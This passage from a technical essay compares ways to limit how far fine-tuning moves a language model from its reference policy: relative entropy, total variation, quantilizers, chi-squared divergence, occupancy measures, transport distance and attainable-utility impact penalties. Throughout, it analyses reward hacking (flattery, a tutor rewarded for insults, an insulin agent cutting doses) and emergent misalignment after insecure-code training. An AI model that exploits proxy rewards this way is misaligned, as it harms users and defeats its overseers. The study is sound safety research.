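A single number also can't predict that the same model will improve on some tasks and get worse on others. After self-distillation on mathematics, one of Wang and colleagues' models improved from 49% to 52% on tool use but fell from 82% to 75% on logic puzzles. Across their experiments, performance mostly improved on tasks that were either very similar to the training task or very different from it. The largest losses were on tasks in between, perhaps because they were similar enough for training to affect them but too different to benefit.

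### What a mathematical bound can guarantee

The limit that Khan and colleagues derived from Pinsker's inequality applies to forgetting only if relative entropy is measured on prompts from the old tasks. The proof shows, one prompt at a time, that if the original and trained models give similar distributions of answers to a question, they must get similar average scores on it. Zero relative entropy on a mathematics problem therefore doesn't guarantee similar scores on a history question.

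Khan and colleagues also plot forgetting against relative entropy and find that the two rise together. But they measure relative entropy on the new task's prompts, so the theorem doesn't explain this relationship. It depends on how training changes a network, and may differ between networks and tasks.

The theorem is more useful for inferring a minimum relative entropy from an observed change in behavior. In one of their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on mathematics, and its score on a science benchmark fell from 66.9% to 45.2%. If the model samples its answers, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average relative entropy on the science questions was at least 0.09 nats. A developer who had measured relative entropy on those questions could have noticed the change without knowing the correct answers.

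A developer can estimate the average change in a model's behavior on ordinary user requests by measuring relative entropy on a random sample of them, although this estimate can miss a large change on a few rare requests. *RL's Razor* argues that measuring change on old tasks is impractical because there are too many to list, but sampling doesn't require a complete list.

### A simple model of forgetting

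*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* models one way that forgetting can happen. It represents the old and new tasks as two bell curves of the same width, and the policy as a mixture of the two with weight w on the old curve. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes D(data‖policy) on new examples only. If the curves don't overlap, this divergence is log[1/(1 − w)] plus a constant. It is smallest at w = 0, because any probability on the old task is taken away from the new examples. Training therefore removes the old task completely, even if the policy already performed it perfectly.

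Now suppose training minimizes D(policy‖target), where the old task's share of the target is a. The best weight is then w = a. Training also hardly distorts the old curve if it is far from the new one. The bound on this distortion contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. The factor is 0.61 at δ = 2, 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.01 at δ = 6. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that training did little harm to very different tasks, but it doesn't explain why the most similar tasks often improved.

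The comparison also changes two things at once, reversing the direction of the divergence and adding the old task to the target. If old examples make up 10% of the data, the first objective keeps a weight of 10% on the old task, so the direction does not decide whether the old task survives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the prompts come only from the new task, and a KL penalty on those prompts does not add the old task to the target.

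Even with the right target, training batches can leave out the old task by chance. If the old task's weight has fallen to 1%, about 53% of batches of 64 samples contain no old examples. Drawing 10% of the samples from the old task lowers this to about 0.06%, and weighting the samples correctly keeps the objective the same.

Chen and colleagues, who introduced this model, showed by simulation that its conclusions depend on the policy having a separate part for each task. A policy with a single bell curve has to move away from the old task to learn the new one. After it learned the new task, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.70 in the reverse direction and 0.64 in the forward direction. With two curves, the reverse direction left the old task largely intact, while the forward direction reduced the overlap by 0.12. But when the new task was far from where the policy's second curve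 started, the reverse direction also caused forgetting.

### When narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment is a more dangerous side effect than a lower benchmark score. Training a model to do something bad in one narrow area can make it misaligned in general, as happened with the models trained on insecure code. Relative entropy on the training prompts can't show whether this has happened. Two models that write the same insecure code would have the same relative entropy from the original on the coding prompts, even if one behaves normally otherwise and the other gives hostile answers to 20% of ordinary questions.

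The difference is easy to detect on ordinary questions. If the original model gave hostile answers to one question in 1,000, raising this to 20% requires an average relative entropy of at least 0.88 nats on those questions. A developer who kept the average below 0.05 nats would limit hostile answers to about 2.3%. In principle, a KL penalty on unrelated prompts can therefore limit the spread of hostile answers without directly opposing what the model learns about code. It does not protect kinds of prompts missing from the developer's sample, and 2.3% may still be far too many.

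A penalty can also stop a model from learning harmless things. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested how several safeguards affect learning on harmless tasks. With a KL penalty, the model could not learn three of the four tiers of the OpSwap dataset. Mixing in other training examples did not affect learning on this dataset, though each result comes from a single run. On another harmless dataset, the KL penalty improved the score by a few points. In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a penalty with β = 0.1 modestly reduced the model's accuracy.

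Padmanabhan and colleagues found similarly uneven results when they used a KL penalty to prevent ordinary forgetting. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the news stories lowered its mathematics score from 37% to 24% without the penalty and to 36% with it, but the penalty reduced its score on the new facts from 45% to 37%. The penalty did not help the 8-billion-parameter Llama model follow instructions. Its score fell from 85% to 68% without the penalty and to 65% with it.

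Any penalty computed on the training prompts opposes the intended lesson along with the side effects. If the lesson requires a large change on those prompts, a strong penalty blocks it, while a weak one may not prevent the side effects. A penalty on unrelated prompts avoids this conflict unless the network can't learn the lesson without changing its behavior on those prompts too.

Developers can also repair a damaged model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that earlier work found several ways to realign such models quickly. To know that a model needs repair, developers have to test it on prompts unrelated to its training.

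## Do other measures of change do better?

Several other measures protect much better than relative entropy against rare harmful acts and errors in the proxy reward, by penalizing high density ratios more severely or by comparing the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses. But a measure based only on probabilities can't distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one. Measures that account for meaning or effects can, if someone first specifies which differences are large.

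### Total variation

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. It is also the share of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other. When the shop's chatbot went from 10% casual replies to 50%, the total variation was 0.4.

A cap on total variation is easy to interpret. With a cap of 0.01, no event's probability can change by more than one percentage point, but an act that the reference never takes could still occur in 1% of responses.

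Cohen and colleagues prove that if a policy maximizes expected reward under a cap on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward. Moving a percentage point of probability uses up the same amount of the cap wherever it goes, so the optimal policy moves probability from the worst responses to the best. In the three-answer example, a cap of 0.2 moves 20 percentage points from the dull answer to the flattering one, and the helpful answer becomes no more likely.

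This happens even if the reference perfectly imitates trustworthy people. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider relative entropy safer, since it at least rules out acts to which the reference gives zero probability.

A penalty on total variation also acts abruptly. If its coefficient is above 3, the three-answer chatbot doesn't change. Between 2 and 3, flattery replaces every dull answer, and below 2 the chatbot always flatters.

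### A cap on the density ratio

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which limits how much more likely any response can become. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a safer alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. Those agents can go wrong when the utility function leaves out something the operators care about. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash in the process.

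A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward, keeps the top share q, and samples from what remains. With q = 0.1, no response becomes more than 10 times as likely as before. In general, if the density ratio never exceeds k, then

Σ P(y) c(y) = Σ Q(y) [P(y)/Q(y)] c(y) ≤ k Σ Q(y) c(y)

for any cost c(y) that is never negative. The expected cost of any harm can therefore rise by at most a factor of k, and nobody has to define the harm in advance. Among all policies that obey the cap, the quantilizer with q = 1/k has the highest average proxy reward.

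In the three-answer example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives the flattering answer 10% of the time and the helpful one 90%. Its relative entropy from the reference is 0.6 nats. The tilted policy with the same relative entropy gives the flattering answer 21% of the time.

The difference is larger for rare acts. A cap of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, keeps the relative entropy at or below 10 nats. It also keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million act at or below 2.2%, whereas a relative entropy budget of 10 nats allows 76%. The cap also limits the expected damage from heavy-tailed harms, provided the reference's expected damage is finite.

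However, the cap restricts good changes as much as bad ones. The office agent in an earlier example made a backup before deleting files in only 0.5% of cases, and its developer wanted 49.5%. That increase requires a cap of at least 99, which would also allow a one-in-a-million act to happen about once in 10,000 cases.

When a cap applies to each step, the changes it allows also multiply over a run. An agent that can double the probability of any action at each of 20 steps can make a sequence of actions about a million times more likely. A cap also doesn't correct mistakes that the reference already makes.

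### Chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence also penalizes high density ratios, but without a fixed limit. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it as

χ²(P‖Q) = ½ Σ Q(y) [P(y)/Q(y) − 1]².

The average density ratio over the new policy's responses is then 1 + 2χ². Relative entropy averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it increases much more slowly when a rare response becomes common.

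With a chi-squared penalty in place of the KL penalty, the optimal density ratio is

P(y)/Q(y) = 1 + [r(y) − λ]/β,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The ratio rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards span a range R, it can't exceed 1 + R/β, while relative entropy allows up to exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and 22,026.

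Huang and colleagues prove that the lower limit still applies, up to a constant factor, when they add a KL penalty to the chi-squared one. They use this mixture because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero.

In the earlier example of a tutor whose reward mistakenly favored insults, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 insults 2.2% of students under a KL penalty but about one in 91,000 under a chi-squared penalty.

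Comparing penalties at equal β may be unfair, since β means something different for each. Huang and colleagues give an example where tuning β doesn't remove the difference. The reference model gives a decent answer half the time, a useless one 49% of the time, and two rare answers 0.5% of the time each, one excellent and one useless. The training data is 100 human comparisons, and there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in it. The reward model may then score the rare useless answer as if it were the excellent one.

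If it does, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the overrated answer 60% of the time under a KL penalty and 3% under the mixed penalty. Even with the best possible β, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives the decent answer only 83% of the time, compared with 93% under the mixed penalty at β = 0.1.

### Why chi-squared divergence tracks reward errors

The advantage comes from how developers train reward models. A reward model learns from the reference policy's responses, so its average squared error on them should be small. Let e(y) be the error on response y and ε the square root of this average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under a new policy P satisfies

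|Σ P(y) e(y)| ≤ √(Σ Q(y) [P(y)/Q(y)]²) × √(Σ Q(y) e(y)²) = ε √(1 + 2χ²).

The chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much less accurate the reward model can become under a new policy. Huang and colleagues prove a similar bound for differences between rewards, because people who compare two responses indicate only which is better.

Suppose a reward model overrates a one-in-a-million act by 100 points and makes no other errors, so ε is 0.1. If the new policy takes the act in 1% of its responses, its average score is 1 point too high, or ten times ε. The relative entropy is only 0.08 nats, but the average density ratio is about 101, and its square root matches the factor of ten.

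Huang and colleagues use this property to prove that, with enough data, an algorithm called χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the reference's responses cover well. χPO changes one line of direct preference optimization, a common direct alignment algorithm. This result strongly supports chi-squared divergence under the third meaning of "conservative", staying where the proxy reward can be trusted.

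The guarantee doesn't make a high proxy reward safe. In the three-answer example, if the average proxy reward must be 1.01, minimizing chi-squared divergence gives a policy that flatters 4% of the time, compared with 9% for relative entropy. If the average must be 1.87, the figures are 43% and 46%, because any policy that scores that high has to flatter often.

Chi-squared divergence, the member of Uffink's family with η = 1, also does worse on the first meaning of "conservative", which is changing only what the requirement demands. It made casual replies and emojis rarely appear together.

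The table compares the measures by giving each a budget just large enough to make the shop's chatbot casual half the time. The last column shows how common a one-in-a-million act could become if training used the whole budget on that act.

| Measure of change | Budget | Highest probability of the act |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Forward relative entropy | 0.37 nats | 31% |
| Reverse relative entropy | 0.51 nats | 5% |
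| Chi-squared divergence | 0.89 | 0.13% |
| Largest density ratio | 5 | 0.0005% |

### From actions to occupancy measures

A policy can also cause harm through many small changes, none of which looks unusual alone. Suppose an agent gives a patient 1,000 doses of insulin and lowers each by a tenth of a standard deviation of the reference's doses. If the doses vary independently and normally, each change adds only 0.005 nats of relative entropy. But the total dose falls by 3.2 standard deviations of the reference's total, far outside its usual range. The relative entropy adds up to 5 nats over the whole run, which a developer who looks only at the average per dose would miss.

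Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E [ Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ],

where 1{…} is 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. If the agent's small reductions in insulin raise the patient's glucose, high-glucose states become more common and the occupancy measure changes.

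Their main theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r > 0 over the reference policy's states and actions. If we express every gain in standard deviations under the reference, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, without the factor of ½ that Huang and colleagues include. The proof idea is to split the proxy into r times the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the remainder can raise the proxy, and any further gain must come from the true reward.

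For example, if r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, true reward must rise if the proxy gains more than 0.6 standard deviations. But a developer can't calculate r without knowing the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no form of penalty on action distributions can give such a guarantee. Penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent in a chat with a single response per prompt, but they differ once a model uses tools or converses over several turns.

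### What the occupancy experiments found

A realistic environment has too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the log density ratio, which they used to calculate the penalty. The table shows median true reward over five training runs, with glucose and traffic scores in thousands. Higher scores are better, so −47.6 is better than −72.6.

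| Training method | Glucose control | Pandemic policy | Traffic control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 | – |
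| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | – |
| Training on true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 | – |

In glucose control, the proxy reward favored spending less on insulin. Penalizing changes in actions did not improve on the reference, but penalizing changes in occupancy came close to the results of training on the true reward. Nearly all of this gain came from measuring change in occupancy instead of actions, since relative entropy between occupancies worked almost as well as chi-squared divergence. For the language model, results with the two divergences differed by 0.13, which is less than the variation between training runs with the relative entropy penalty.

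Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty coefficient for each method by looking at the true reward, which developers usually can't do. Their reported results therefore show what each penalty can achieve with good tuning, but not how easy it is to tune in practice.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy to do well under the worst of them. With rewards again in standard deviations, their method maximizes

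r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

This is also a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Subtracting the squared proxy gain from χ² removes the part of the change that directly raises the proxy, so only the rest counts as a risk. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 1, this theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the earlier one.

Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case results than the earlier method across the environments they tested, and that its true and proxy rewards remained competitive. Training the discriminator more thoroughly also made the earlier method visit fewer states and actions that the reference never visited.

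Those unfamiliar states remain a weakness because the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there, which could be arbitrarily low. In theory, the penalty in such states is infinite, but a discriminator trained on limited data may not recognize them. Liu and colleagues found no unvisited states in the pandemic and glucose tests, but they note that the discriminator may have missed some, and they consider the problem open.

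### Distances that take account of meaning

None of these measures accounts for the fact that "yes" and "yeah" mean the same thing, but optimal transport distance, also called Wasserstein distance, can. It is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between responses, where c(y, y′) is the cost of moving it from y to y′.

Suppose the distance between "yes" and "yeah" is 0.01, and the distance from either to a catastrophic act is 1,000. A policy that used to say each word half the time and now always says "yes" has moved 0.005. A policy that now commits the catastrophic act in 1% of responses has moved 10. Measured by relative entropy, the first change was larger.

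*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question about a picture of a cat. Switching from "cat" to "kitten" should count as a smaller change than switching to "table". The method measures distances between tokens using the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token inside the network.

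GPT-4 compared the outputs of a 2-billion-parameter model trained with each of several alternative penalties to those of a model trained with the usual reverse KL penalty. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the alternative.

| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Transport distance | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| Chi-squared | 54.0% | 34.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 20.4% | 42.4% |
| Total variation | 5.2% | 37.6% |
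| Forward relative entropy | 4.0% | 56.4% |

Transport distance did best on both tasks, although each evaluation used only 50 prompts at a time. Its lead was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose summaries GPT-4 preferred 53.2% of the time. The chi-squared penalty did well on summaries but worst on dialogue, so its theoretical advantages don't guarantee better everyday answers. Total variation and forward relative entropy produced very poor summaries, which Na and colleagues attribute to unstable training caused by extreme density ratios.

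These tests measured quality, not safety, and a transport penalty has a serious weakness as a safety limit. Ignoring the smoothing that makes it practical to compute, the optimal policy replaces each of the reference's responses y with whichever y′ has the highest value of

r(y′) − β c(y, y′).

This formula does not include the reference's probability of y′, so a response that the reference never gives can become certain if its reward is high and its distance is short. If all distinct responses are a distance of 1 from each other, transport distance equals total variation.

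The resulting policy depends on the distances between answers. In the three-answer example, let β = 0.5 and suppose that the helpful and dull answers are 1 apart. If the flattering answer is 6 away from both, the policy gives the helpful answer 99% of the time and the flattering answer 1% of the time, as before. If the flattering answer is only 1 away from both, the policy always gives it.

Token embeddings are a risky source for such distances. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be close. The distance between "5" and "50" may also be short, even when the numbers are drug doses.

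### Measures of impact

Impact measures score an action by its effect on the world, regardless of how often the reference policy would take it. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a general form in which the agent's reward is r − β d(s, s′), where s is the state after the action, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures the difference between them. The designer has to choose both d and the baseline.

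*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) defines the difference by what the agent could still achieve. The designer supplies several auxiliary reward functions, which represent other goals the agent might have. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward that the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The penalty for an action is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

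where a₀ is doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe one way to scale this, which is to divide it by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀), the total value of the goals after doing nothing. The agent then subtracts λ times the scaled penalty from its reward.

Suppose the office agent has two auxiliary goals, retrieving a client's file and freeing disk space. Deleting the file earns a reward of 1 for tidying, and doing nothing earns 0.

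| Action | Value for retrieving the file | Value for freeing space | Reward minus penalty, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Delete after a backup | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Delete without a backup | 0 | 0.60 | −0.47 |

The agent makes a backup even if the reference rarely did. Under relative entropy, careless deletion would be the smaller change because the reference did it so often.

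Preserving an agent's ability to achieve a few auxiliary goals can also protect its ability to achieve others, because closing off options tends to make many different goals harder to achieve. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* found that agents tended to remain able to optimize the correct reward even when it was not among the auxiliary rewards. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single randomly generated auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects in a larger simulated world.

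Overman and Bayati point out that the original method requires computing the optimal value of every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replace the optimal values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models, and adjust λ during use to keep harm below a target rate.

The penalty could miss a harm that leaves the agent's own options intact. For example, a chatbot that gives a user false medical advice may be just as able to achieve its auxiliary goals afterward. The baseline can also be wrong. It is dangerous for the agent that warns nurses to do nothing, but the penalty treats doing nothing as no change.

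### Who supplies the notion of distance?

Relative entropy, total variation, chi-squared divergence and a density-ratio cap need only a reference policy and a limit or coefficient. Occupancy measures also require someone to decide what counts as a state. If a developer includes a patient's glucose in the state but not their blood pressure, the measure won't detect a change in blood pressure. Transport distances and impact measures require judgments about which outputs are similar or which goals to preserve. These judgments let a measure distinguish a change of wording from a disaster, but a mistaken judgment can make a disaster count as a small change.

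For the fourth meaning of "conservative", the digit experiment in *RL's Razor* favors relative entropy over total variation, but it did not test most of the other measures.

| Measure | (1) Only the required change | (2) Rare harms stay rare | (3) Proxy reward stays reliable | (4) Other behavior stays the same | What someone must supply besides the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | Good | Weak | Helps, but misses rare large errors | Some evidence of less forgetting | Nothing |
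| Total variation | Poor, since all gains go to the top-scoring responses | Very weak | Weak | Weaker evidence than for relative entropy | Nothing |
| Density-ratio cap | Mixed, since a quantilizer drops low-scoring responses | Strong | Good, since it also caps errors | Covers only the prompts used | Nothing |
| Chi-squared divergence | Mixed, since it can link unrelated features | Fairly strong | Strong if squared errors are small under the reference | Covers only the prompts used | Nothing |
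| Chi-squared on occupancy | Mixed | Fairly strong, including harms that build up over time | Strong if the correlation is known | Covers only the situations used | A definition of states |
| Transport distance | Depends on the distances | Weak if a harmful response is close to a normal one | No general guarantee | Covers only the prompts used | Distances between outputs |
| Attainable utility preservation | Not its aim | Good for harms that close off options | Limits side effects of a wrong reward | Limits effects on the world, not changes in style or skill | Auxiliary goals and a baseline action |
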